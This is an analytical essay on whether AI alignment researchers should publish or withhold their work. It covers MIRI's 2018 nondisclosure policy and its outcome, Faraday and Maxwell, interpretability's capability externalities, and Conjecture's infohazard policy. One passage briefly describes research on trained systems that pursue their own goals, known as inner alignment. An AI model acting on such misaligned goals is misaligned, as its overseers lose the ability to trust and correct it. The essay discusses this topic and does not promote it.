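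Muehlhauser's model was the Polymath Project. In January 2009 the mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved a harder problem than the original. Muehlhauser thought the institute had done something similar, if more slowly, when Yudkowsky's posts on decision theory led to proposed solutions, a workshop and a mailing list.

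The decision theory posts do support him. Dai could publish a theory in August and correct it in February without asking an editor, and being wrong did Dai very little harm. The comparison with Polymath is weaker than it looks, though, because Gowers began with a precise problem and the participants could all recognise a valid step. They also worked in public from the first day, while the institute's discussions moved to a mailing list and a workshop that most readers couldn't attend.

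In the 2012 exchange, Muehlhauser said that plenty of journals would probably publish the kind of papers the institute wrote, and that some already had, though he feared that *Communications of the ACM* might reject an article he had written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as too philosophical. He added that if a journal demanded 30 hours of useless revisions, the institute could go elsewhere, since its researchers weren't seeking tenure.

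The institute was short of people to write papers, which helps explain gaps of five or eight years that are too long to blame on slow journals. Muehlhauser estimated in the video that it had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written", with the conceptual work already finished. At two months each, the time Wentworth later needed to explain one result, writing them all would have taken one person five to seven years.

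### Knowing the right people

In June 2012 Muehlhauser described a three-hour discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano and Anna Salamon, a colleague at the institute, that covered more ground than a 20-page paper could. This is the strongest evidence that conversation was a good way to do the research. But the four could cover so much because they shared a great deal of background that nobody had written up, and outsiders missed out on it.

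Public writing didn't always help people who lacked that background. Muehlhauser complained that readers of a well-known online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson could interpret every other paragraph in five ways and had no references to check. His opponent in the 2012 exchange replied that organised blog posts with citations would remove the advantage of papers. Muehlhauser thought writing such posts would take far more effort than it sounded, and that Yudkowsky in particular found such work very difficult. In Muehlhauser's view, an author who had made that effort might as well turn the post into a paper.

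Papers could also reach people with no connection to the group. Muehlhauser said that the researchers Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny had become interested in catastrophic risks through a paper by Bostrom. Another participant said that Bostrom's papers had greatly increased their own interest, partly because of peer review but mostly because the papers were clear, rigorous and self-contained.

### Old ideas under new names

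Authors who don't cite earlier work may repeat it. *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012) compares Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong with academic literature, and reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already found the decision procedure behind timeless decision theory. Spohn published his version from 2003 onwards, and Yudkowsky had apparently not come across it. Both started from Judea Pearl's causal graphs and added a node for the agent's decision process, which Spohn called an intention node and Yudkowsky called a logical node. They then cut the node off from its causes and chose the value with the highest expected utility.

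Spohn's work only partly overlapped with Yudkowsky's. One commenter pointed out that Spohn lacked the idea of a decision as the output of an algorithm that other agents might also be running, and so couldn't give a good argument for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Reading Spohn would have saved Yudkowsky part of the work, but he would still have had to develop that idea himself. The same commenter thought that another LessWrong member's early approach to cooperation between AIs was essentially what game theorists already called program equilibrium.

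Missing references also made the group look less competent than it was. Yudkowsky's account of free will is a form of compatibilism, the view that free will is consistent with determinism, which philosophers have debated since at least the time of Hume. A critic in the comments had found no discussion of the standard objections on LessWrong, yet many members considered the question closed. The critic thought an outsider would attribute this confidence to ignorance. Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that most specialists who take a side are also compatibilists, but readers of the original essays had no easy way to find that out.

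The right person can reduce insularity with little effort. The 2012 comparison listed only works that came to mind, and its compiler doubted that Yudkowsky should have spent his own time looking for references. However, the list appeared three years after Yudkowsky's summary of timeless decision theory, when LessWrong members had already built a vocabulary around the theory.

This habit continued after 2018. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, complained that safety researchers kept reinventing or renaming existing work. One of his examples was "superposition", their term for a network representing several concepts with the same neurons, which he connected to older research on "entanglement". A new name can mark a real difference, as with Yudkowsky's algorithms, but when authors don't cite the older work,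 readers have to work out for themselves whether there is one.

### Karnofsky's criticism and the push for papers

The institute also lost support because it explained its arguments poorly. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to assess the institute. In May 2012, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend it. Karnofsky (2012) made several objections to the institute's case but said they weren't a tight refutation, because its arguments were "too vague for such a rebuttal to be possible".

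One of Karnofsky's objections was to the assumption that a very powerful AI would be an agent pursuing its own goals. He pointed to Google Maps, which ranks possible routes and leaves the choice to the user, and asked why AGI couldn't be a tool of the same kind. He had read a very large proportion of the institute's output and talked at length with its supporters, some of whom had dismissed his doubts as a layman's misunderstandings. He still hadn't found a clear answer, so even for someone with unusually good access, conversation didn't make up for the missing document.

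Karnofsky also thought the institute published little for its size and avoided tests of its own competence. He wanted it to seek achievements that outsiders could recognise, because organisations without such feedback rarely notice when they are failing. GiveWell (2011) published a conversation in which Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the institute, also said he would like to see its research produce more insights and tools for making AGI development safer.

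Muehlhauser, who had read Karnofsky's post in draft, generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". This was a large concession, because donors cannot evaluate answers that SI had not written down. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, the post became the most upvoted in LessWrong's history. By September, four months after it appeared, it had drawn published replies from both Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, which years of private discussion had not done.

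In a comment below his 2011 video, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, said that he already talked "almost non-stop" to colleagues about the need to publish their research, and that he was squeezing in hours to write papers himself. But he didn't want most of the papers to go through journals. He valued the paper format because it made him write clearly, organise the argument and cite other people, and because the staff had no time to talk individually with every interested researcher.

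The institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, published a technical agenda at the end of 2014. In it, Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein described six research topics and explained why they had chosen them. The agenda gave outsiders something to work on and a way to judge progress. When MIRI (2016) took questions from the public, Soares pointed to five open problems he had named the year before and argued that a new result, logical induction, was serious progress on two or three of them.

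In the same session, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, said the institute was giving priority to hiring researchers who could "write well and quickly". MIRI evidently still regarded writing as a bottleneck, five years after Muehlhauser asked for people to write up its backlog.

When asked about MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year, Soares said it had probably spent too much time on write-ups. Its accounts of logical induction and a new machine learning agenda were important to get right, but he thought the researchers could have written less, and faster. Another candidate, he said, was that he had overestimated how many concepts MIRI shared with Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed its research that year. This "burned a lot of time" when he was explaining MIRI's reasoning to the funder. MIRI could save time by polishing its papers less, but readers who didn't share its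 concepts needed more explanation. Two years later, MIRI decided to keep most new results internal.

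## MIRI's policy of not publishing by default

On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would usually release a result only if it expected a particular safety benefit from doing so. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first AI research group to abandon the practice of openly publishing all its findings.

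Soares (2018) explained the policy in a long post, written with help from several colleagues, that remains the fullest case anyone in alignment has made for doing research instead of explaining it. He cautioned that he was trying to convey what he believed and didn't expect to persuade every rational reader. Still, his reasons are specific enough to test. He feared that MIRI's insights might help other people build more powerful AI, but most of his other reasons would apply equally to results that nobody thinks are dangerous.

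### What MIRI was working on

The policy mainly protected a programme MIRI had started in 2017, based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Soares named the programme's themes but gave no technical details. The most ambitious theme was finding an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a network a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces its errors. It produces capable systems whose inner workings nobody designed and hardly anyone can understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method that produced systems people could understand from the start, even if the method was slower or harder to use.

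The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and ran experiments on alignment problems they considered deeper than any yet tried in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Earlier work at MIRI had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but good engineers could contribute to this programme. Soares called it "blue sky" research and expected most outsiders to see no practical use in it.

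The purpose was deconfusion, which Soares illustrated with infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides? The question baffles a ten-year-old and would have baffled the best mathematicians of 1700, but it doesn't baffle a mathematics student today, because Georg Cantor and others worked out coherent concepts that teachers could pass on. Soares thought that talk of "aiming" an AI at a goal was still confused, as talk of infinity was before Cantor. In his example, though, the student benefits only because somebody eventually explained the concepts. Soares agreed that MIRI's findings would have to reach other people eventually, and MIRI was betting that it could explain them later.

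MIRI still published some work. Its *2017 in review* (2018) pointed to public work on the AI Alignment Forum, including an introduction to "embedded agency", the problem of how an agent should reason when it is a small part of the world it reasons about.

### Would explaining less be faster?

Soares wrote that MIRI was in a hurry, and that it could reach the critical insights sooner by concentrating on new research instead of exposition. But sharing a method can be the quickest way to finish developing it. Soares thought this work was hard to divide among many people. Some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been, so researchers may have to work through them in order.

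Sequential work can justify putting off an explanation. But Soares also said the new programme could use many more people, and MIRI set a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019. If ten recruits could speed up the work, some outside researchers probably could too, and MIRI wouldn't have had to pay them.

How much time could the institute have saved? Suppose its researchers spent a share *e* of their time on exposition. Suppose also that if they stopped, each hour of research would become less productive by a share *d*, because fewer outsiders would offer ideas and corrections. Their total output would change by a factor of

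(1 − *d*)/(1 − *e*),

so the policy would speed them up only if *d* were smaller than *e*. If exposition took 20 per cent of their time and outside feedback added 10 per cent to their productivity in this sense, they would get 12.5 per cent more done. Over three years, that is worth about four and a half months of work. (These figures are invented.) A single critic who could have kept the team out of a six-month dead end would be worth more. This makes *d* very hard to estimate, since the average comment may be useless while one comment in a hundred saves half a year.

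Soares acknowledged that writing up research also produces insight. His example was MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. He wrote that the authors became less confused while writing it.

### What Faraday published

MIRI's other main reason for waiting to publish was that half-formed ideas help few readers. Soares compared the institute's early results to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century physicist who discovered many electrical and magnetic effects. Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey his intuitions, which James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. Soares concluded that most scientists could reasonably ignore Faraday's journal and wait for Maxwell, and that Faraday didn't need to promote the journal.

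But Faraday published a great deal. He discovered electromagnetic induction, the effect behind electric generators, on 29 August 1831 and reported it to the Royal Society on 24 November. That report began his *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, a series of papers he continued for more than 20 years and collected in three volumes. Maxwell wrote in the preface to his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) that he had resolved to read no mathematics on the subject until he had read the *Experimental Researches*. He relied on these papers, which Faraday had written for other scientists. Faraday's private laboratory diary wasn't printed until the 1930s.

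Faraday did hold back one important idea. In March 1832 he left a sealed letter at the Royal Society, suggesting that magnetic effects take time to travel and spread like ripples on water. Like Galileo's anagram, the letter was meant to establish the date of the idea. Nobody opened it until 1937, so it helped no one. But in 1846 Faraday published a short, openly speculative paper suggesting that light might be a vibration in lines of force. Maxwell cited it in 1865 and said it proposed in substance the same theory of light as his own. Very few people could have used Faraday's speculation in 1846, but Maxwell, who was then a schoolboy, later could.

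Maxwell's own version needed distilling too. He used 20 equations in 1865, and Oliver Heaviside condensed them in the 1880s into the four that students now learn. Heaviside, a former telegraph operator, had left school at 16 and taught himself from Maxwell's *Treatise*. If Maxwell had shared his work only with people he already knew to be suitable, he would hardly have chosen Heaviside.

Soares also mentioned Archimedes, who could solve some calculus problems nearly 2,000 years before anyone turned calculus into a method that people could teach. Archimedes tried to pass on his way of finding results in a letter to Eratosthenes, hoping that others would use it to discover new theorems. But the letter dropped out of circulation, and the mathematicians who developed calculus in the seventeenth century had his finished proofs without the method behind them. A scholar found the text in 1906, under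 the writing in a medieval prayer book. The example is better evidence for making more copies of a method than for waiting to publish it.

Soares had stronger evidence from MIRI's own readers. Machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, and he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood their purpose. He inferred that they weren't getting much out of his "current ramblings". But he also admitted, and apologised, that his academic papers did a bad job of explaining what had confused him beforehand, so these readers might still have found a better explanation useful.

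The few outsiders already working on the same confusions as MIRI were the people most likely to use its ideas, so they were the readers to consider, not the typical machine learning researcher. Soares accepted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with them. Such outsiders had helped before; for example, his list of advances to which MIRI had contributed included Dai's updateless decision theory.

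### Closed rooms and solitary researchers

The most original argument for the policy was that it would help researchers think. According to Soares, many people at MIRI flinched away from ideas whose possible dangers they hadn't yet thought through. The institute had therefore tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a tedious approval process and everybody's active support. Researchers reported thinking more freely there and brainstorming more widely. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and put off considering its dangers until they wanted to release it more widely. They would also think less about how their work might look to an audience.

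This is plausible, and people who swap drafts in private documents will recognise it. But MIRI's evidence was how the sessions felt to participants, and it didn't compare the ideas produced in closed and open rooms. MIRI (2020) later observed that small retreats often produced unusually good conversations, and presumed that much of their energy came from being new and short, though it suspected other causes as well. People also need privacy only while they are talking, so the argument supports a rule against repeating conversations without permission, but it gives no reason to keep the results private once the researchers have judged them safe. Boudreau and Lakhani's mixed group had this kind of arrangement, working in private for a week before sharing its code.

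Soares added that solitary or geographically isolated people have often done early scientific work. He suggested that isolation lets them develop a new way of looking at a subject without constantly translating it into everyone else's terms. He compared them to start-up founders who prefer to work in secret, though he didn't consider the gain in focus a major reason for the policy.

On LessWrong, Ben Pace supported this point with a passage by Alexander Grothendieck, one of the most influential mathematicians of the twentieth century, about the confidence he gained from working alone between 1945 and 1948. Grothendieck spent much of that time reinventing a theory of measure that Henri Lebesgue had published more than 40 years earlier. He didn't regret it, and the independence may well have been worth three years. But he did his most celebrated work later, while leading a large seminar near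 Paris, and Jean Dieudonné helped turn his ideas into thousands of printed pages.

Examples of successful loners are weak evidence because historians rarely write about the isolated researchers who got nowhere. Faraday wasn't isolated either, since he worked at the Royal Institution in central London and lectured there to large audiences. Soares argued that ideas spread quickly once they become coherent, and cited *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the risks of advanced AI. That book is several hundred pages of exposition, so it is an odd example for a policy that made exposition a secondary priority.

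### The losses MIRI expected

Soares acknowledged that the policy had disadvantages. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers, and harder to evaluate them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with them. Outside researchers would no longer receive its insights in time to build on them. Visitors and colleagues elsewhere would give it less feedback. Donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their support, and secrecy would cause social friction and add administrative work. He also noted that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the more likely someone else would waste time rediscovering it.

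He expected these losses to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to make up for the loss in recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about slowing outsiders down, but he thought the institute would probably suffer the other losses in full. He still forecast "a significant net speed-up" to its research, but he didn't say how large it would be or what to compare it with, so nobody could later check whether it had happened.

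The only public figures that bear on the policy's effects are for recruitment and funding, and they show no clear effect. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported three new research staff and expected to have made six to eight hires by the end of 2019, rather than the ten it had wanted. It also ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018. One participant joined full-time and four became interns, so the workshops brought in some recruits whom published research might otherwise have attracted.

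MIRI had 637 donors in 2018, 16 per cent fewer than the year before, and the number of new donors fell by 27 per cent. But the policy was public for less than six weeks of that year, and a cryptocurrency boom had increased donations in 2017. By 2020 MIRI was receiving more than $6 million a year, most of it from Open Philanthropy. Secrecy evidently didn't prevent it from raising money from a large funder, which can send people to ask questions, but small donors have to judge from what they can read.

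### How readers responded

LessWrong members discussed the policy in the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the announcement. Pace thought that keeping research closed was a very bad strategy for outreach and building the field, but that it made sense for an organisation interested only in research progress. David Manheim, who knew of a similar problem in biosecurity, agreed that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss is a real drawback.

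Donald Hobson pointed out that the announcement had left out trainees. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, to find out whether they were suited to it and start thinking along the right lines. Hobson suggested posting rough scraps once MIRI was confident they were safe, because dedicated readers would work through them anyway. This is a strong objection, since MIRI relied on such readers. Soares wrote in the announcement that people often needed months or years to come round to MIRI's worldview, and he recommended several books and essays to potential recruits. MIRI was still benefiting from earlier explanations while giving less priority to writing new ones.

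Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. But Turner understood the reasons for the policy and thought it might be beneficial.

John Maxwell cited a NASA practice in which three teams write the same program independently. The spacecraft goes with the majority when the programs disagree, because all three are unlikely to contain the same bug. Maxwell argued that several independent alignment teams would also be unlikely to overlook the same fatal flaw. Secrecy helps keep teams independent, but NASA's method works only because the programs are compared, and MIRI had set no date for comparing its results with anyone else's.

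Comments from Maxwell and another reader, Charlie Steiner, also showed what kind of feedback MIRI was giving up. Maxwell pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses, one for finding the best value of a mathematical function and one for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, and suspected that this was causing needless confusion. Steiner questioned whether an alternative to gradient descent could do what MIRI hoped. He argued that any system that can recognise cats in pictures will be complicated, so changing the kind of model probably won't make it easy to understand. Both comments might have been wrong, or MIRI might have had good answers, but the two readers had only a few sentences about the research to work with, and none of the thread's 12 comments came from MIRI's staff.

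### From excitement to failure

In November 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to "die soon", and that some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually provide a way to attack every basic alignment problem. A few months later, MIRI described its progress in 2018 as "steady and significant" but much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. In December 2019, it again reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

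Readers couldn't easily check these reports. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, predicted how much progress MIRI's public research would make in 2018, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and later rated the results himself.

| Research area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world larger than itself | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent can hand over to a successor it can trust | 2 | 1 |
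| How to stop parts of an agent working against the whole | 2 | 2 |
| Other work | 2 | 2 |

The public research fell short of the prediction in three areas and matched it in the other two. But MIRI cautioned that more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so the ratings didn't reflect its overall progress. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether the work had gone badly or had just been kept private. The policy also ended MIRI's practice, unusual for a research group, of making forecasts and scoring them in public, because MIRI couldn't foresee what it would disclose.

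MIRI's leaders gave up on the programme two years after announcing the policy. In December 2020 MIRI published a statement by Soares that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. One reason was that the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left before somebody built AGI. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research.

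### What outsiders can learn from it

The failure is very weak evidence against the policy, because ambitious research usually fails whether or not anyone publishes it. Suppose an open programme of this kind had a 10 per cent chance of success, and secrecy either raises that to 15 per cent or lowers it to 5. The programme would fail 85 per cent of the time if secrecy helps and 95 per cent of the time if it hurts. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 53 per cent confident after the failure that secrecy hurts. The slow pace also does not refute the forecast that secrecy would speed up the research, since the researchers might have been even slower in public.

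The failure would be more useful to other researchers if they knew its cause. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another team should try again. If the problem was too hard for a small group in 2018, it might be worth returning to with today's AI tools. If the theory was wrong, anyone working from similar assumptions needs to know. Publication might not have settled the question, since Soares had seen everything and was still uncertain. But a specialist in type theory, the branch of logic that MIRI's programmers relied on, could have examined the theory, and an experienced engineer could have examined the code. Without publication, nobody outside MIRI can tell whether Steiner's doubt had anything to do with the failure.

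When the policy was announced, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it seemed useful for a research organisation to try this, if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. It has generated very little data, and MIRI doesn't appear to have published a technical account of what it tried. Even one of its older results was slow to appear. In 2018 Soares said that he had solved the original version of a problem about how an agent can trust its successors, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI still described the paper as forthcoming in its review of that year.

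MIRI's public work from these years had more visible effects. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, a MIRI intern, published *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators. It analyzes what happens when training produces a system that pursues its own goals, and it gave the field the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making those goals match the ones used in training. MIRI named two other public projects, including infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting of 2020. It also warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so comparing the two isn't a fair test of the policy. Still, the 2019 paper had outside co-authors, who couldn't have joined the project without knowing about it.

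### Secrecy between colleagues

A research group that closes itself to outsiders can make up for some of what it loses if its members talk freely with each other. *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* describes the ideal as a central organisation where the best researchers work, "open on the inside, closed to the outside", and complains that MIRI hadn't lived up to it.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described working there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation with close ties to MIRI.) She left before MIRI announced the policy, but she wrote that many of her colleagues were already working on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. She and others were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project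 might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but felt she had misunderstood or misconstrued him in some of the conversations she described. He recalled that various researchers had wanted to do closed research, and that long discussions followed about how much each project could keep private, including who was working on it. He remembered telling people to come to him if they were having trouble, so that everyone could get back to research. Taylor answered that she had heard the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She had objected to it and thought it might have been changed afterwards.

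Their accounts differ mainly on where the rule came from and how firm it was. Military and intelligence organizations routinely restrict information to people who need it, because anyone who knows a secret may let it slip. But learning that a colleague has a secret project reveals almost nothing about its contents. MIRI could have let researchers say they had a secret project and decline to discuss it, which would have protected the contents nearly as well.

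A rule against asking colleagues about their work is especially hard to reconcile with the 2018 argument for closed research. Soares wrote that researchers benefited from being able to share insights internally before anyone had worked out whether they were safe to release. Such a rule would have removed much of that benefit. A group of 15 researchers has 105 possible pairs, and an executive who hears about every project would have to guess which pairs could learn from each other. The researchers would often find out within a few minutes of conversation. Taylor's account doesn't establish how MIRI worked after she left, and MIRI's public reports don't describe its internal rules in enough detail to settle the question.

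After the programme failed, MIRI went back to explaining itself in public. In 2021 and 2022 its leaders published discussions and essays on why they thought alignment was so difficult. Soares had argued in 2018 that plenty of other people were doing outreach and that MIRI was better suited to research, but in 2023 the institute began to put policy and communication ahead of research. Its leaders had lost most of their hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public and politicians had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

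## Withholding research because it is dangerous or commercially valuable

MIRI kept its results private partly because explaining them would take time and partly because they might help other people build more powerful AI. A company may also keep a result private because it is worth money. In each case, outsiders see only that no paper appears, so the people responsible can give whichever reason sounds best. A company that wants to protect a product can say that the research behind it is dangerous, and so can a researcher who never got round to writing, perhaps sincerely.

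### Telling the reasons apart

Offering to write up a result for free can help show whether a researcher is withholding it deliberately or is only short of time. A researcher who is only short of time will accept. If the researcher refuses, it helps to ask who may see the result and what the organisation does with it.

| Reason for silence | Who may see the result | Does the organisation use it in its own products? | When the silence should end |
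|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining takes time | Anyone who asks | If it is useful | When somebody has time to write |
| The result could do harm | People who will guard it, including some at rival companies | Only if the product doesn't spread the danger | When a defence exists or the danger has passed |
| The result is worth money | Staff and paying partners | As soon as possible | When rivals catch up |

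An organisation can sincerely withhold research for both reasons. A faster way to train neural networks is commercially valuable, and many alignment researchers would also call it dangerous. The best evidence of which reason matters more to an organisation comes from cases where the two conflict, such as when a company shares a dangerous finding with a competitor's safety team, or gives up sales to keep the finding from spreading.

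Most decisions to withhold research are consistent with both safety and commercial motives. In September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. That limit may well prevent attacks, and it also shows investors how powerful the product is.

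### The argument from harm

The case for withholding alignment research because it is dangerous has four premises.

1. Some discoveries that help people align AI also help them make it more capable.
2. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which discoveries these are.
3. Nobody can take a discovery back after publishing it.
4. The harm from more capable AI arriving sooner would outweigh the help with alignment.

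Without the last premise, the others would justify care but not silence.

Soares illustrated the second premise with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a floor is between 3.9 and 4.1 metres long and between 2.9 and 3.1 metres wide, its area is between 11.31 and 12.71 square metres. Ordinary arithmetic multiplies 4 by 3 to get 12, without showing how far off that might be. The interval method is safer but takes more work, so discovering it could never speed up the calculations inside a neural network. Researchers did, by contrast, rely on probability theory when they invented machine learning, even though it can't sort pictures of cats by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it.

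Soares thought MIRI should spread its discoveries as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but he was much less sure if they were like probability theory. He couldn't tell which they were like, so he favoured delaying their release, possibly for a very long time.

The example supports the second premise better than it supports the policy. Nobody who read the first work on games of chance in the seventeenth century could have foreseen image classifiers. But a mathematician who followed the policy would have had to keep probability secret for 300 years, and the world would have gone without insurance tables and clinical trials.

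MIRI has had at least two false alarms. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled in Soares's post that the institute had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with timeless decision theory. Yet machine learning researchers weren't using either. These cases aren't evidence about the results MIRI withheld, since it released only what it had judged safe.

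Soares conceded that the danger matters less if AGI is close, because a new theory would have too little time to influence how people build it. He didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case. But MIRI's other main argument, that it was in too much of a hurry to write, is strongest when AGI is close, so somebody who is confident about the timing should give full weight to only one of the two arguments.

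How badly must people predict danger before publishing nothing is the best policy? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field produces 1,000 results, each worth 100 units to alignment, and that 20 of them would also do 10,000 units of harm each. A reviewer decides what to publish and wrongly withholds 98 of the 980 harmless results.

| Policy | Results published | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
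| Publish everything | 1,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | −100,000 |
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer catches 16 of the 20 | 886 | 88,600 | 40,000 | 48,600 |
| Reviewer catches 10 of the 20 | 892 | 89,200 | 100,000 | −10,800 |

Having a good but fallible reviewer decide what to publish works better than publishing everything or publishing nothing. Publishing nothing is the best option only if the reviewer misses nearly half of the dangerous results, or if a single mistake would be far worse than the table assumes. Soares held views close to both of these.

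### Would somebody else find it anyway?

A common reply is that secrecy achieves little because somebody else will soon make the same discovery. That is often true, but rediscovery also reduces the benefit of publishing. If alignment researchers would have found the result within a year, publication saves them at most a year. The reply is strongest when capabilities researchers are likely to find the result first, because withholding it then keeps it only from people working on safety. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so this must happen fairly often.

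Physicists once withheld a result with some success. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, at Leo Szilard's urging, kept back a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. The next year a German physicist measured graphite that wasn't pure enough and got a discouraging result. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered. Fermi and Szilard knew exactly how their measurement could be used. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) distinguished withholding that kind of result from holding back physics in general because it might vaguely help with a bomb, which the commenter thought would have made no difference.

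### The dispute over interpretability

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post because interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, had helped researchers design a new type of language model. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. The designers of H3, a new type of model meant to handle long texts with less computation, used this finding to work out what earlier designs of that type were missing. Chan recalled in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that people in AI safety worried on Twitter that interpretability had just advanced capabilities.

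Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no single rule would suit every case. They suggested showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. A basic discovery about how networks learn would call for caution, while a tool for detecting some property of a model, or another example of a known mechanism, would not. They also warned that most of the harm would come from a few results, so a researcher who has safely published five minor papers has learned little about whether a major one is safe.

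The first commenter on the post argued that so few people work on interpretability, compared with capabilities, that publishing must help safety more. Another answered that interpretability had been harmless only because it wasn't yet any good. On this view, understanding a network well enough to align it also means understanding it well enough to improve it, and "it's all one tech tree". Past publications can't refute this view, because the harm is supposed to start only once the research succeeds. The view also implies that no important discovery will be safe, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to publish only the safe ones.

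Others worried more that secrecy would harm the research. One commenter quoted the blogger 1a3orn, who argued that interpretability needs good software as well as insights, and that software improves because thousands of people use it, complain and fix small things. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years on, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. This is the strongest argument for openness in the discussion, because a closed group can't supply thousands of users, however good its ideas. The argument applies less well to agent foundations, which produces theorems and definitions.

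The evidence since then is mixed. In the same later comment, Chan wrote that several papers had credited interpretability for advances in capabilities, but that as far as he knew none had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He added that each case is very weak evidence because so few such advances last, and that a single lasting one could matter a great deal. H3 may turn out to be one that lasts. It was a forerunner of the Mamba architecture, and Nvidia has since released language models built largely from Mamba layers, though it is hard to say how much of this is due to the work on induction heads.

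The answer also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts informal studies of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier words, and credits them with "numerous fundamental improvements". The essay treats this as a success and recommends looking for more methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. Soares would have seen the same record as a reason for caution. The first premise of the harm argument is therefore well supported for studies of current models, but has much less support for the abstract theory that MIRI was protecting.

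### Conjecture's policy, step by step

Most arguments about dangerous research don't address who should decide what. Conjecture, an alignment company in London, published its full internal policy for handling such research in 2022. The policy covers only information that could speed up AGI development, and explicitly excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. For example, it covers a new technique for training networks faster. It even covers Conjecture's interest in a technique somebody else has already published, since revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique.

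The policy classes each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Members of named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation, may know about a private one. The policy advises using the private category sparingly because its boundaries are vague.

When a project begins at Conjecture, its leader meets the "infohazard coordinator", who was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. They discuss what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should. Anyone may ask for a project to start as a secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should be secret by default.

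Releasing information is harder. A secret project becomes private only if every member and the coordinator agree. A private project becomes public only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders and suggested Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and Wentworth as possibilities. An employee who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job. If Leahy is the suspect, the next person in line decides the case.

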